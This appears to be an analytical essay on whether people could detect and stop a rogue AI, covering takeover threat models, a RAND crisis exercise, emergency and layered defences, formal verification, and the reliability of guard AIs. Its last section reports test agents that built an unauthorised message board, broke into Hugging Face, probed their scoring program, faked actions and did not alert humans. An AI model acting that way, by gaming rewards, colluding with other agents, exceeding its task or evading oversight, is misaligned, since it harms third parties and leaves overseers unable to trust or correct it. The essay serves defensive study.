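People face most of the same limits as the agent. Neither side can forecast the weather two months ahead or guess a good encryption key, and both have to wait for the results of a ten-year experiment. Where a limit like this affects both sides equally, intelligence gives no advantage, so resources matter more, and people start with far more of them. But the agent may still predict much of what people do, even if, as *Unpredictability of AI* argues, people can't predict a system more intelligent than they are.

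The need for experiments can hold the agent back more if it has to keep them secret. It can't openly order equipment or recruit a thousand patients for a purpose it is hiding. An agent working as a trusted research assistant would have less trouble, because people would run many of the experiments and give it the results.

AI's dependence on electricity and human labour is the limit that most clearly favours people. A blackout lasting months would kill many people, but humanity lived without electricity for nearly all of its history, and no data centre can run without it. This advantage is also the most likely to disappear. Chaos will limit prediction just as much in ten years, but companies are spending heavily to build machines that can do without human labour. A reward-seeking agent that cared about the distant future could wait for those machines, provided it expected to remain in use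 that long.

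## Could people notice the threat and act together in time?

As long as AI runs on electricity and repairs that people provide, people could stop a rogue AI by withholding them. They would have to complete four steps:

1. Detect that something is wrong.
2. Identify an AI as the cause.
3. Agree on a response.
4. Carry it out.

Failure at any step wastes humanity's advantage in numbers. Thousands of electrical engineers can't stop an agent if they don't know which building to disconnect. If people notice the damage but blame another country, they may fight that country instead. If they know the cause but can't agree what to do, those willing to act may control too few of the machines. Even if they agree, they still need a way to shut off the right systems.

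Small chances of failure add up. If a response takes four steps, and each has a 90% chance of success once the earlier ones have succeeded, the whole response has a 66% chance of success (0.9⁴). At 80% per step, the chance falls to 41%. Delay also gives the agent time to spread. Suppose it controls 1,000 machines and doubles that number every day. People would face 8,000 machines if they responded after three days, and about a million if they responded after ten.

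Events in 2026 showed problems at the first two steps. When hundreds of OpenAI agents took part in a break-in at another company in July, OpenAI noticed only after the victim reported it, according to ai-monitor's *#waskannschonpassieren* (2026), a German summary of a letter from the UK government's AI Security Institute. The letter also describes Anthropic's internal platform, where about 30,000 agents work at once. An automatic monitor flagged about 100,000 logs of their activity, and people read around 50 of them, or one in 2,000. Reviewers presumably choose the most suspicious logs, so an agent is less likely to escape notice than this ratio suggests, but they depend almost entirely on the monitor to identify those logs.

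Identifying the cause can take longer than noticing the damage. Hackers attacked Britain's work and pensions ministry in late November. Investigators were still at work on 30 November, when the Prime Minister's Office published *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026). In it, Prime Minister Andy Burnham could say only that the attack's speed and nature suggested that AI tools had enabled it. Confirming this would still not have shown whether a person was directing those tools.

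### The Robot Insurgency exercise

RAND has tested how officials might handle such uncertainty. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes four runs of an exercise called Robot Insurgency, which began in spring 2025. In each two-hour run, participants played members of the US National Security Council's Principals Committee, the senior officials who advise the president in a crisis.

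The four groups had 11 to 14 members each, 50 in all. Seventeen were current or former government officials, and 33 were analysts from RAND and elsewhere. One group of 12 had only one government participant, while another consisted entirely of current and former officials.

In the first half, a cyberattack has killed 26 people in Los Angeles and disrupted self-driving vehicles, drones, robots, and water and power systems across the country. Other countries report similar attacks, and nobody knows who is responsible. In the second half, a week later, the government has confirmed that uncontrolled AI agents carried out the attack. They have spread through computer systems worldwide and are taking over factories, but they don't communicate and their motives are unknown.

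The participants' main disagreements in the first half came from the question of who had done it:

- If China was responsible, they considered the attack an act of war and wanted to move first in places such as the Taiwan Strait.
- If terrorists were responsible, they wanted a broad international coalition, preferably including China.
- If a rogue AI was responsible, they wanted to work with China immediately to lock down networks before it spread.

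If people wrongly blamed a country for an agent's actions, they could lose cooperation they might need to stop the agent. The United States, for example, could hardly mobilise against China while asking for its help. The agent would gain a lot from such a mistake even if it had done nothing to cause it.

Participants looked for actions that would make sense whoever was to blame, such as protecting critical infrastructure and isolating data centres that the attackers might have compromised. This would save some of the time lost to investigation. But in every run, they doubted that the government could shut down vulnerable systems on a large scale. They had no list of what to disconnect first, private companies owned most of the equipment, and some of it came from foreign manufacturers. They also worried that a shutdown would damage the economy.

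Two of the groups discussed what to ask of the public. Some participants thought civilians might have to help, perhaps by destroying dangerous machines. Others feared that civilians would destroy equipment needed for the recovery. Neither group reached a consensus.

Smith and colleagues draw three priorities from these discussions. The government should be able to analyse AI systems and cyberattacks quickly, probably with help from AI companies, which employ most of the experts. Critical infrastructure needs backups and secure communications. Officials need a detailed response plan before a crisis begins. Participants in every run also wanted a private channel to China for discussing rogue AI, set up in advance so that both sides would already be familiar with the threat.

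### What the exercise leaves out

An exercise like this is good at finding gaps in preparation. If experienced officials can't name the systems they would disconnect, that is a real problem that people can start fixing. The groups' split over China is also useful to know about, because real officials might split too.

But the results are very weak evidence about the odds of winning. The first step was completed for the participants when 26 people were killed in the script, and the second when they were later told the cause. Nobody played the AI, so it couldn't respond to the participants' decisions, and nobody played the Chinese government, so we don't know whether it would have helped. The participants also never had to carry out their decisions.

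Many participants thought an effective response to a rogue AI might be nearly impossible because the agents had already spread so far. The designers had written that spread into the scenario. In another respect, the scenario may be too favorable to people, because a patient agent would have waited to attack until they could no longer stop it.

RAND plans to rerun the scenario with some of the missing capabilities, such as fast attribution, to see whether they help. This would test the recommendations better than the participants' opinions do.

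### Cohen's estimates for prevention

Cohen expects the decisive human response to come much earlier. By his definition, people can't shut off a dangerously advanced agent once it turns against them, so they have to stop anyone from deploying one. In *AI X-risk >35% mostly based on a recent peer-reviewed argument*, he considers three ways this could happen:

| How people prevent deployment | Cohen's credence |
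|---|---:|
| Governments pass and enforce laws against it | 20% |
| A small group stops everyone, using conventional weapons, spyware or less advanced AI | 15% |
| A small group stops everyone, using a dangerously advanced AI that avoids at least one of his six assumptions | 13% |
| **Total** | **48%** |

For the first route, Cohen lists 13 conditions, most of which require a particular country to pass a suitable law. He gives the European Union a 90% chance, China 75%, the United States 60%, and Russia and Iran 50% each. Russia and Iran would also meet their conditions if nobody able to build advanced AI wanted to live there. If the conditions were independent, the chance of meeting all 13 would be about 0.1%. Cohen puts it at 30% because he hopes that countries will act together. He then gives governments about a two-in-three chance of enforcing the laws successfully, which lowers the estimate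 to 20%. Almost all of this estimate therefore depends on countries influencing one another or reacting to the same evidence.

The other two routes involve a group that monitors or attacks all the relevant people and computers, at home and abroad, without permission from some of the governments involved. Cohen gives a 35% chance that somebody tries this and a 28% chance that somebody tries and succeeds, which implies that four attempts in five would work. That rate seems very generous for something so difficult. Cohen doubts that any existing organisation has the ambition, since it would have to threaten programmers in England, Israel and the US defence department as well as in Russia.

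Cohen adds the three figures as if no two routes could ever succeed in the same future. This gives the highest total that his credences allow:

- If the routes never overlap, the chance that at least one succeeds is 20 + 15 + 13 = 48%.
- If they are independent, it is 1 − (0.80 × 0.85 × 0.87), or about 41%.
- If the two smaller possibilities occur only in futures where the laws would have worked anyway, it is 20%.

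There is some reason to expect that laws and a small group acting alone would rarely both be available as ways to stop dangerous AI. If enforced laws had already stopped it, no group would need to act alone. But the two routes also share causes. A frightening incident might persuade governments to pass laws and a small group to prepare its own plan, and without such an incident, humanity might not have either option.

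Cohen wants to show that the risk is high even on generous assumptions, so he reasonably adds his credences, the treatment most favourable to survival. The resulting 48% should not be read as his best guess. If all five of his routes to survival were independent, including the two that don't involve prevention, his minimum risk of catastrophe would rise from 39% to about 52%. A critic who thinks he is too pessimistic therefore has to dispute the individual credences, because adding them already favours survival.

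These estimates also leave out agents too weak to meet Cohen's definition. People might stop such an agent mid-attack, and the attack might then frighten governments into passing the laws he has in mind.

### Cooperation after a visible warning

Countries have sometimes acted together quickly once a danger became obvious. British scientists reported a hole in the ozone layer over Antarctica in May 1985, and in September 1987 governments agreed on the Montreal Protocol, a treaty limiting the chemicals responsible. The United States and the Soviet Union agreed to set up a direct line between their capitals eight months after the Cuban missile crisis of 1962 nearly led to nuclear war.

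Companies can sometimes act faster than governments. A computer worm called Conficker began spreading in November 2008 and infected millions of machines. By February 2009, Microsoft and other organisations had formed a group to block the internet addresses from which the worm could collect instructions. They did this without knowing who had written the worm, which supports the RAND participants' interest in responses that don't depend on identifying the attacker. But millions of machines stayed infected for years, and the worm could not improve its own plans, as an advanced agent might.

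Warnings also seem to have changed some minds about AI in 2026. Enikos' *«Συμμαχία των Προθύμων» για το AI* (2026), a Greek report on an analysis by Politico, says that Burnham at first needed persuading to appoint a separate cabinet minister for AI. After four months in office, he said it was unthinkable how much more serious the issue had become. The year before, Britain had been much less interested in international agreement. Like the United States, it refused to sign a declaration on AI governance at a summit in Paris, according to China Focus' *AI Governance Research as the Proving Ground for U.S.–China Cooperation*.

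Burnham now wants countries to agree on a "Manchester Compact" during Britain's 2027 presidency of the G20, a group of major economies. According to the Prime Minister's Office, it would have four parts:

- AI does what people want, and they can tell when it goes wrong and step in.
- Developers are open about the risks and report incidents quickly.
- Independent experts can check how developers manage the risks.
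- The public can be confident that AI serves good purposes and stays out of the hands of bad actors.

The first three parts match the first two steps of a response fairly well, and the right to step in is part of the fourth. A separate British bill would require essential services to report serious cyberattacks within 24 hours and extend security rules to data centres. If an agent doubled its machines every day, people who received a report after one day instead of eight would face 1/128 as many machines.

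The compact is only a proposal. Even if every G20 member signed it, officials would still need the ability to find and disconnect an agent, which a statement of principles does not provide.

The White House has also taken steps to establish a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents, according to *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) by Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive. A hotline is close to what RAND's participants wanted, and it could save days in a crisis if each side believed what the other told it.

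Governments can also pressure a developer directly. The Washington Examiner's *US and China reportedly set to have artificial intelligence talks in September* reports that the Trump administration pressed Anthropic to disable access to two models worldwide after a hacking incident linked to China. In such a case, officials know which company to call, and the company controls the computers. An agent that had copied itself onto other people's machines would be much harder to deal with.

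Early warnings would probably come from weak or reckless agents. People could learn a lot from stopping these agents, but they could become overconfident if they assumed that later agents would make the same mistakes.

### Competition between states

A visible warning in July did not produce tighter international rules by September. About seven weeks after the break-in by OpenAI's agents gave possible evidence of a wider problem, G20 ministers agreed on the Carolina Principles, which the United States had proposed. The Star's *US strikes light-touch AI regulation accord with G20 members* (2026) reports that the principles ask governments to avoid creating new AI regulators and to consider the downsides of delaying new products. According to TechRepublic's *G20 Backs U.S. Push to Avoid New AI Regulators* (2026), every member supported the principles, including China and Russia, and they favour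 basing rules on demonstrated harm rather than hypothetical risks.

This approach is sensible for most products, because regulators can correct a mistake after somebody has been hurt. It works badly for a takeover, because by the time people had proof, they might no longer be able to correct anything. The agreement does show that the United States, China and Europe can agree on AI policy within months when they all want the same thing.

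Britain will have a harder task, because it wants G20 members to accept limits. The G20 works by consensus, so one government can block a text. The Next Web's *The US will ask the G20 not to build anything* points out that a country with most of the leading developers has less to gain from international oversight than a country with none. Enikos lists obstacles to the compact, including American reservations, Chinese ambitions, disagreements inside the British government and warnings from technology companies.

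Relations between the United States and China, the two leading AI powers, are also unsettled. On 2 October, shortly after the summit that produced the hotline plan, The Star published *Trump rejects calls to work with China on AI safety* (2026). In July, 29 countries, not including the United States, had signed an agreement in Shanghai to create a World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization based in China, according to the Washington Examiner's *China built an AI empire for the global south* (2026). All 193 UN members also took part in a dialogue on AI in Geneva that month, according to Brookings' *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US China divide*. More meetings can help officials get to know each other, but in an emergency they would need to know which body to turn to.

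### Would developers slow down?

Developers face a similar conflict between caution and competition. If one company pauses alone, it loses customers and influence, and its rivals may build the same system a few months later. Each might prefer that everybody slow down, yet still keep going because it doesn't trust the others to stop.

In late September, six large American technology companies joined President Trump in signing an accord on "super intelligence". The companies committed to internal controls, audits and board oversight (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*), which could help developers notice a problem sooner. But the accord is voluntary and creates no legally binding rules (Kanchwala, 2026, *Which Tech Leaders Signed The Voluntary Super Intelligence Accord*), so a company under pressure could abandon it.

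Anthropic's position shows how quickly voluntary commitments can change. In February 2026 the company dropped its commitments to pause unilaterally. Critics cited that decision in November in a public statement calling it unsafe. Amodei called for the industry to slow down in the autumn, but his November essay still describes stopping or pausing AI development as "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first. He says Anthropic would stop if it came to believe nobody could build AI safely.

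Amodei now proposes a law that would make developers wait 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable model to help build its successors. It would also require risk assessments, outside testing, and independent evaluators inside the companies. Anthropic has delayed one training run by six weeks and will try a 14-day waiting period of its own.

Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, estimates how much time these measures would buy. Lifland works at the AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*. The median estimates from its model are:

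| Measure | Delay to full automation of AI research | Delay to automation of nearly all office work |
|---|---:|---:|
| 14-day waiting period | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks |
| 60- to 90-day waiting period | About 2 months | 3.5 to 5 months |

In the model, the six-week training delay pushes dangerous capabilities back by only two or three days, because other research continues in the meantime. Lifland thinks this is a slight underestimate. The figures assume that developers keep the waiting period in place throughout the rapid phase of AI progress. The projections are rough, but they suggest that a delay of several weeks at one company may not give the world several extra weeks.

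Lifland also thinks that making the risk very small would take many years of slower development. The American lead over China is much shorter, so he expects an international agreement to be necessary. He would pause AI research as soon as possible, partly to show China that the United States was serious, and would resume slowly if negotiations failed. Amodei and Lifland disagree mainly about how long it will take to learn to build superintelligent AI safely. If it took only a year or two, one country might manage it alone.

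### The cost of switching off

Economic dependence on AI could make people hesitate even after they agreed in principle on the danger. Suppose shutting down a suspicious system would cost its owner $1 billion, while leaving a rogue AI running would cost the world $1 trillion. For the world, a shutdown is worthwhile if the chance that the AI has gone rogue is above 0.1%. But if the owner counts only $10 billion of the damage as its own, it will wait until that chance is above 10%.

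The more the owner's business depends on the system, the more evidence of danger the owner will want before shutting it down. A shutdown at a hospital or a power company could also kill people, so officials would want stronger evidence before ordering one. A few false alarms would make them more reluctant. An agent that had made itself useful for years would benefit from this hesitation without having to deceive anyone about the harm a shutdown would do.

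Governments could limit the losses from a shutdown in advance by keeping manual controls and backup systems, and by agreeing to compensate companies if the shutdown turned out to be unnecessary. Both measures would be expensive in years when nothing went wrong, but they would be much easier to arrange than a worldwide agreement because each country could begin on its own.

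## Which defences could stop such an agent?

Manual controls and backup systems help only if somebody installs them before a crisis. A government might try other measures, such as shutting down the internet, after an agent had already spread. Engineers can test and repair a prepared defence for years, but an emergency measure has to work the first time, against an agent that may have expected it. An emergency measure also causes damage when people are least able to cope with it.

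### Three emergency measures

In the RAND paper *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI*, Vermeer (2025) considers three options the United States could use, alone and at short notice, against a rogue AI that had copied itself around the world. Vermeer assumes that the AI threatens an imminent catastrophe and might survive without human maintainers.

The most drastic defence is to detonate nuclear weapons in space. Each explosion would send an electromagnetic pulse to the ground to damage the electronics and power equipment the AI needs. Nobody knows how well this would work, and there is no practical way to find out without doing it. Buildings weaken the pulse, and a windowless one with metal siding cuts its strength to about a tenth, so a data centre might survive. The strongest part of each pulse would cover only about 100,000 square kilometres, so covering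 a tenth of the world's land would take around 150 weapons.

Electromagnetic pulses from nuclear weapons could wreck power grids and communications that people depend on, and other nuclear powers might mistake the launches for a first strike and retaliate. An AI with shielded robots or stored backups could recover, while people would have lost the computers they needed to fight it. Vermeer concludes that using the pulses may not be a viable option.

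The purpose of shutting down the internet would be to stop the AI from spreading further and its copies from coordinating. But the internet has no central switch. The United States could try to make the largest network operators stop carrying traffic, but most of them are probably based abroad. The directory that turns website names into numerical addresses is an easier target, because only 12 organisations run its central servers and nine of them have their headquarters in the United States. However, an AI could use the numerical addresses directly. Physically disconnecting everything would involve more than 1,000 exchange points and hundreds of undersea cables, as well as satellites and private networks.

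A shutdown would also disrupt banks, emergency services, factories and the armed forces. Vermeer thinks that the first two methods might be feasible for a while, but that cutting all the physical connections is not. Even a successful shutdown would only contain the AI. People would still have to find and remove every copy, and organise this without the internet.

The third option is to fight the AI with specialised AI tools. One kind, which Vermeer calls digital vermin, would copy itself onto as many machines as possible to use up the computing power that the rogue AI needs. Another kind, "hunter/killer AI", would look for and delete the rogue AI's copies. The main obstacle is that a tool under tight human control might be too limited to beat an unrestricted opponent, while a tool with enough freedom to win might itself get out of control. However, people could give a hunter/killer AI whole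 data centres to run on, whereas the rogue AI might have to steal computing power from many separate devices.

These tools would do less damage to infrastructure than the other two options, unless they became a problem themselves. Vermeer considers them more likely to work, but still highly speculative.

Vermeer suggests that a government might use AI tools first, then an internet shutdown, and nuclear weapons as a last resort. But the later measures could stop the AI tools from working. A hunter/killer AI needs a network to reach infected machines, and the electromagnetic pulses from nuclear weapons might destroy the data centres it runs on.

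Vermeer concludes that existing tools probably can't defeat a rogue AI that has already spread worldwide, which makes prevention and planning with other countries more important. This supports the premise that such an agent could win, but only for the last stage of a contest. Vermeer leaves out local measures, such as cutting the power to a data centre, because they would not have global reach. They would be the obvious thing to try against an agent still confined to a few known buildings.

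### One gap or many layers

People often say that attackers have the advantage because a defender must protect everything, while an attacker needs only one gap. Suppose that a country has 100 power stations and that each has a 99% chance of resisting an attack. If the outcomes are independent, the chance that at least one station falls is

1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 63%.

How much this matters depends on what the agent gains from a single success. Capturing one laboratory that holds a dangerous pathogen might be enough to cause a catastrophe, but capturing one power station out of 100 would not give the agent control of a country. If it had to capture at least five stations, its chance of success would be only about 0.3%.

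Defenders can also combine several layers of defence, none of which has to be very good, so that an attacker must get through all of them. Suppose that anyone who wants to control a power station must get past a barrier between networks, then a login system, and then an operator who approves unusual commands. If each layer independently stops 90% of attempts, the chance of getting through all three is 0.1³, or 0.1%.

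An agent that could keep trying would still get through eventually. After 1,000 independent attempts, its chance of at least one success would be about 63%. The defenders therefore need alarms as well as barriers. Suppose that each failed attempt has a 10% chance of alerting somebody who then shuts the agent out for good. The chance that the agent ever gets through falls to

0.001 / (0.001 + 0.999 × 0.1) ≈ 1%.

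The attacker is now the one who can't afford a mistake.

These calculations fail if the layers share a weakness. Suppose there is a 5% chance that the agent can deceive a manager who has the power to override every layer. The chance of a successful attack is then 0.05 + 0.95 × 0.001, or about 5.1%, which is 50 times higher than before. Adding a fourth layer that the same manager can override makes almost no difference:

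| | Three layers | Four layers |
|---|---:|---:|
| Layers fail independently | 0.1% | 0.01% |
| 5% chance of a shared weakness | 5.1% | 5.0% |

Taking away the manager's override would help far more than adding another layer.

Defences often share weaknesses. In July 2024 a faulty update to one company's security software crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers, which grounded flights and disrupted hospitals. The organisations affected had installed the software as a layer of defence. That crash was an accident, but a skilled agent would look for such weaknesses on purpose, so a calculation that assumes defences fail independently probably overstates how well any defence would work against it.

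### Defences that people can prepare

Hardening infrastructure means making it difficult to break into and easy to repair. Operators can keep important controls disconnected from other networks, store spare parts, and practise running equipment by hand. When hackers cut off electricity to about 225,000 customers in Ukraine in December 2015, engineers restored it within hours by going to the substations and operating the switches by hand, which did not require the software the hackers had compromised.

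This kind of recovery matters as much as keeping attackers out. In *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance*, Jackson (2026) argues that countries competing over AI should make resilience and risk management central to their strategies. If an agent needs people to be helpless for months, a power grid that engineers can restart in a day might defeat its plan, even if the first attack succeeds.

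A more ambitious goal is to make infrastructure so secure that even a superintelligence couldn't seize it. *hardening against ai takeover is difficult but we should try* discusses an optimistic RAND paper on designing practical safeguards of this kind. According to the essay, success would also protect people from a criminal, hostile state or company using an obedient superintelligence to seize power. Even AI models that anyone can download would no longer threaten humanity's survival. This is a large advantage over making a single AI safe, which doesn't protect against the AIs that other people build.

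Hardening is designed to stop intruders, but an agent might not need to break in. If a power company has put the agent in charge of its grid, the agent already has access. For hardening to help, the company would have to keep some controls out of the agent's reach, even where handing them over would save money.

Guards, locks and restricted networks at data centres make it harder to steal a model's weights, the numbers learned in training that are needed to run a copy. Physical security is also meant to ensure that people can switch the machines off.

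Strong doors that keep thieves out of a data centre would also keep engineers out if an agent controlled the locks. Cutting the grid connection wouldn't shut the agent down, because the backup generators would start. Operators need a way to cut every power source by hand, from a place they can reach without using any system the agent might control.

Biosecurity protects people from one of the few threats that RAND's earlier study considered a plausible cause of extinction. In *Physical Approaches to Civilian Biodefense*, RAND researchers studied how Americans could protect themselves from a catastrophic pathogen before vaccines or drugs were available. They considered three kinds of pathogen:

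- A "fast" pathogen spreads rapidly from person to person.
- A "silent" pathogen spreads widely before anyone has symptoms.
- A "saturating" pathogen multiplies in the environment and threatens animals and plants as well as people.

For the first two, the researchers recommend larger stockpiles of respirators and air cleaners. A detection network that can recognise unfamiliar pathogens would give early warning of a silent one. A saturating pathogen might require sealed structures where people could live for a long time, and these need more research. The researchers prioritise workers who keep hospitals, transport, water and electricity running, because other systems would fail without them.

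Defenders can also stop a contagious disease without blocking every infection. Suppose that each infected person would normally infect three others, and that respirators and air cleaning each independently prevent half of the infections. Each person then infects 3 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.75 others on average, and the outbreak shrinks. These defences work much less well if people start using them late, which is why a pathogen that spreads unnoticed is so dangerous.

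Biosecurity and hardening computer systems are useful even if no agent attempts a takeover, because epidemics and criminal hackers already exist, so governments that disagree about AI could still have reason to pay for them.

### Proving that software lacks certain faults

An agent trying to break into computers would probably look for faults in their software, which AI models have become very good at finding. Anthropic's *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026) cites CyberGym, a test of this skill, on which language models went from finding under 20% of vulnerabilities at the beginning of 2025 to over 85% in 2026. Defenders can use the same models to find faults first. But if a program has 20 faults and a search has an 85% chance of finding each one, the chance of finding all of them is 0.85²⁰, or about 4%, and an attacker may need only one that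 the search missed.

Defenders also have to fix what they find. In six months, Anthropic used its models to find more than 29,000 possible vulnerabilities in important open-source software, but people had time to review only about 6,000. At that rate, reviewing the remaining 23,000 would take almost two years, even if the models found nothing new. An attacker can skip the review and try a suspected fault to see whether it works. Faster searching may therefore help attackers more than defenders until reviewing and repairing also speed up.

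Formal verification can rule out whole categories of fault without finding them one by one. It proves mathematically that a program has some property for every input the proof covers. A program that multiplies two 32-bit numbers has 2⁶⁴ pairs of inputs, and testing them all at a billion per second would take about 585 years. A proof can cover them all at once, just as algebra shows that (a + b)² = a² + 2ab + b² without trying any numbers.

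These proofs used to be extremely expensive. Verifying seL4, the core of an operating system, took about 20 years of skilled work. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) describes how its model Claude proved security properties of 123 open-source libraries, which are collections of code that other programs reuse. Anthropic did this in collaboration with Theorem. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) explains the procedure, which worked roughly as follows:

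1. The researchers started with existing fuzz tests. A fuzz test feeds a library a huge variety of inputs to see whether any of them makes it crash.
2. They turned each test into a precise claim about the compiled program. For every input smaller than 64 megabytes, it would exit normally, with no crash, memory error or failed internal check.
3. Claude wrote a formal proof of the claim.
4. The core of Rocq, a proof-checking program, verified every step.

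Claude proved such claims for 239 entry points, the places where the tests feed input into a library, and fixed some bugs. The project took a few weeks. Claude couldn't prove the claims for some targets, and Anthropic is publishing those unproved claims.

The libraries could still have other bugs. The proofs cover only the chosen entry points, and they assume that each program does one thing at a time, has a fixed amount of memory and runs on a version of Linux that behaves as the researchers modelled it. They also apply to programs compiled for RISC-V chips, but Anthropic acknowledges that most people run this software on x86 or ARM chips.

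Researchers are working on that gap. Leip (2026), in *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification*, presents what the security company Zellic believes is the first published proof covering a complete run of a standard type of Linux program on an x86 chip. This is considerably harder than on RISC-V. The routine that compares two pieces of text takes 14 instructions in the RISC-V version and 316 in the x86 version that Leip's team had to analyse. The x86 proof assumes, among other things, a specific model of processor and no outside interference with the program. An agent that had already broken into the computer would violate the second assumption.

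A correct proof can also prove the wrong thing. In *The proof is in the spec*, Tolmach and Klaus (2026) stress that a proof shows only that its model of the program meets its specification, the exact statement of what the program should do. If the specification for a sorting program requires only that the output be in alphabetical order, a program that always returns an empty list satisfies it. Tolmach and Klaus say that as AI makes proofs easier to produce, most of the difficulty moves to choosing the right specification and assumptions.

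A banking program could run without ever crashing and still let customers withdraw money from each other's accounts. This is a logic bug, a violation of an unwritten rule about how the program should behave. Anthropic's *Finding logic bugs without general-purpose bug oracles* (2026) notes that logic bugs rarely cause the failures that automated tools detect. The researchers tested four ways of using language models to find them, and the simplest worked best. But finding more logic bugs doesn't prove that none are left.

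Unlike most other defences, a proof about a program doesn't get weaker as the attacker gets smarter. If the proof's assumptions hold, even a superintelligence can't find an input that crashes a verified program, just as it can't beat a careful player at tic-tac-toe. It would have to attack something the proof doesn't cover, for example by deceiving an employee who has the password. Each verified program therefore leaves the agent fewer ways to use its greater intelligence.

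### Could other AIs defend people?

The case for the winning premise usually compares an agent with unaided people, but people could have powerful AIs on their side. In the Elo system, an agent with an 800-point lead over people has an expected score of 99%. If people had the help of an AI only 100 points weaker than the agent, the agent's expected score would fall to

1 / (1 + 10^(−100/400)) ≈ 64%.

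Chess ratings can't measure a real struggle for power, but an advantage in resources does matter much more when two sides are about equally skilled. People would start with most of the world's computers, factories and money. As Vermeer notes about hunter/killer AI, people could openly give their AIs large amounts of computing power, while a rogue AI might have to scrounge for its own.

This argument assumes that the allied AIs are on humanity's side. The reasoning in Cohen, Hutter and Osborne's 2022 paper applies to them as much as to the agent they are supposed to stop. Suppose that developers build a guard AI and reward it for every attack it blocks. If it learns its goal from those rewards and plans far ahead, it too has reason to take control of the signal that reports the attacks. People would then face two reward-seeking agents, neither of which would have any reason to leave humans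 the energy they need.

Rivalry between the agents might still protect people for a time. Each would make the other less likely to succeed at a takeover, and an agent that expects to fail has reason to keep doing honest work. This protection would disappear if the agents could agree to divide the resources, or if one became much stronger than the other.

Adding guards helps only if they don't all fail together. If each of ten guards had an independent 20% chance of joining an attack, the chance that all ten would join is about one in ten million. If they were copies of the same model, that chance could be close to 20%. If different companies had trained them in similar ways, it would be in between.

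The danger is smaller if the allied AIs are not long-term reward-seekers. An AI that cares only about the next hour gains little from a takeover that takes years. Cohen's estimates include the possibility that a small group could use an AI that avoids at least one of the six assumptions to stop everyone else from deploying dangerous AI. So the argument doesn't show that every possible ally would turn against people, but it does mean developers can't treat skill at defence as evidence of loyalty.

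People don't need an AI ally to be loyal when they can check its work. The proof checker Rocq would reject a false proof whatever Claude's reasons for writing it, so people can use a proof that passes without trusting Claude, provided they understand the specification and trust the checker. The same is true of any defence that is hard to design but easy to check. A hunter/killer AI is much riskier because it would have to act on thousands of machines faster than anyone could review its decisions, and people might not find out whether it was loyal until they had released it.

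## What does the behaviour of AI systems so far show?

As far as anyone knows, no AI system has tried to take over the world, so the evidence comes from smaller cases. The closest is a break-in in July 2026, when agents that OpenAI was testing attacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and data. Nobody had told them to. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) gives the company's account. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), published the same day, draws on about 1,300 records of what the agents did and how they reasoned.

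### The break-in at Hugging Face

OpenAI was running ExploitGym, a test of hacking skill. Each agent had to break into a piece of software through one particular weakness and bring back hidden data, called a flag, as proof. OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents and meant each to work alone, without internet access. About 95% of the agents that took part in the attack ran on an internal research model that OpenAI did not intend to release, and the rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol.

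Some of the tasks were probably impossible. Before the incident, OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks, and these 198 made up 93% of the tasks the agents later discussed with each other. Agents that were stuck looked for other ways to pass. Some found they could leave messages where other agents would see them, and this grew into a message board that OpenAI had not authorised.

METR counts roughly 1,200 agents on the board and more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of the agents joined the attack on Hugging Face. When the attack began, 533 agents had been on the board for at least four hours, and over 90% of them took part.

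The agents divided the work. One sent out hundreds of assignments, and others took charge of particular parts of the attack. METR thinks the group reached some goals that a single agent of similar ability probably could not have reached, even with a very long time. By 12 July, a day after their first serious breach, agents had administrator-level access to several groups of Hugging Face's servers. The agents also got in each other's way, and one complained that another kept ignoring its requests to pause.

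### Were the agents seeking reward?

METR used an AI model to sort the reasons of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour. An agent could have several reasons:

| Apparent reason for joining | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---:|
| Information about the program that scored them, or access to it | 97 |
| Solutions to their task, or records of earlier attempts | 89 |
| Shared equipment or passwords | 66 |
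| Helping other agents | 21 |

For about 60 of them, the scoring program seemed to be the main reason. METR did not have time to check these classifications in detail.

This looks a lot like the behaviour that Cohen, Hutter and Osborne predicted with their box and camera. OpenAI wanted the agents to find weaknesses in software and used the score to measure whether they had. The agents studied how the score was produced and tried to influence that process directly. Some gave up their own chance of passing to learn how the scoring program worked and report back to the others, which is an experiment on the reward channel.

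But an agent can be very good at hacking and still be wrong about what its reward depends on, as these agents were. Within hours, they had worked out how to produce the flag for any task. They had also read a paper about ExploitGym that led them to believe the scoring program would check how they had obtained each flag. OpenAI's version made no such check, so they could have passed by handing in the flags. They broke into another company for information they did not need, and OpenAI says this did not improve their scores.

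The agents also differed from the one in Cohen's argument, which cares about its own reward. One agent still had a lot of time left when others urged it to end its run for the group's benefit. It hesitated, then agreed. Copies with separate reward channels should find it hard to take risks for each other, but these copies did so repeatedly. METR did not notice any agents sharing in the benefits while leaving the work to others.

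One explanation is that the volunteers often believed they had already disqualified themselves by seeing the flag, so they had little to lose. Another, suggested by OpenAI, is that the habit of communicating carried over from training in which agents worked in teams. If so, developers may train copies to cooperate without intending to. The incident is weaker evidence about agents that seek only their own reward, because the agents involved seem to have had other motives too.

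METR's account does not suggest that the agents wanted lasting control of anything, either. They often reasoned about getting past automatic security checks, but very rarely about hiding from people. METR had to rely on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models involved in the attack, to read most of the records. It found that the model tended to adopt the agents' point of view. At least 96 of the records also contained actions the agents had faked, though all the examples METR found were small tests.

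Many agents recognised that the attack was outside their task. As in Vaid's experiments on cheating, agents seemed to be influenced by what other agents were doing, and one justified continuing partly by noting "peers doing it". A few refused to take part. METR found between three and six agents that considered alerting a person, and none that tried to.

### How people found out and how it ended

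| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 12 May | During training, an agent leaves a note asking other agents for a file |
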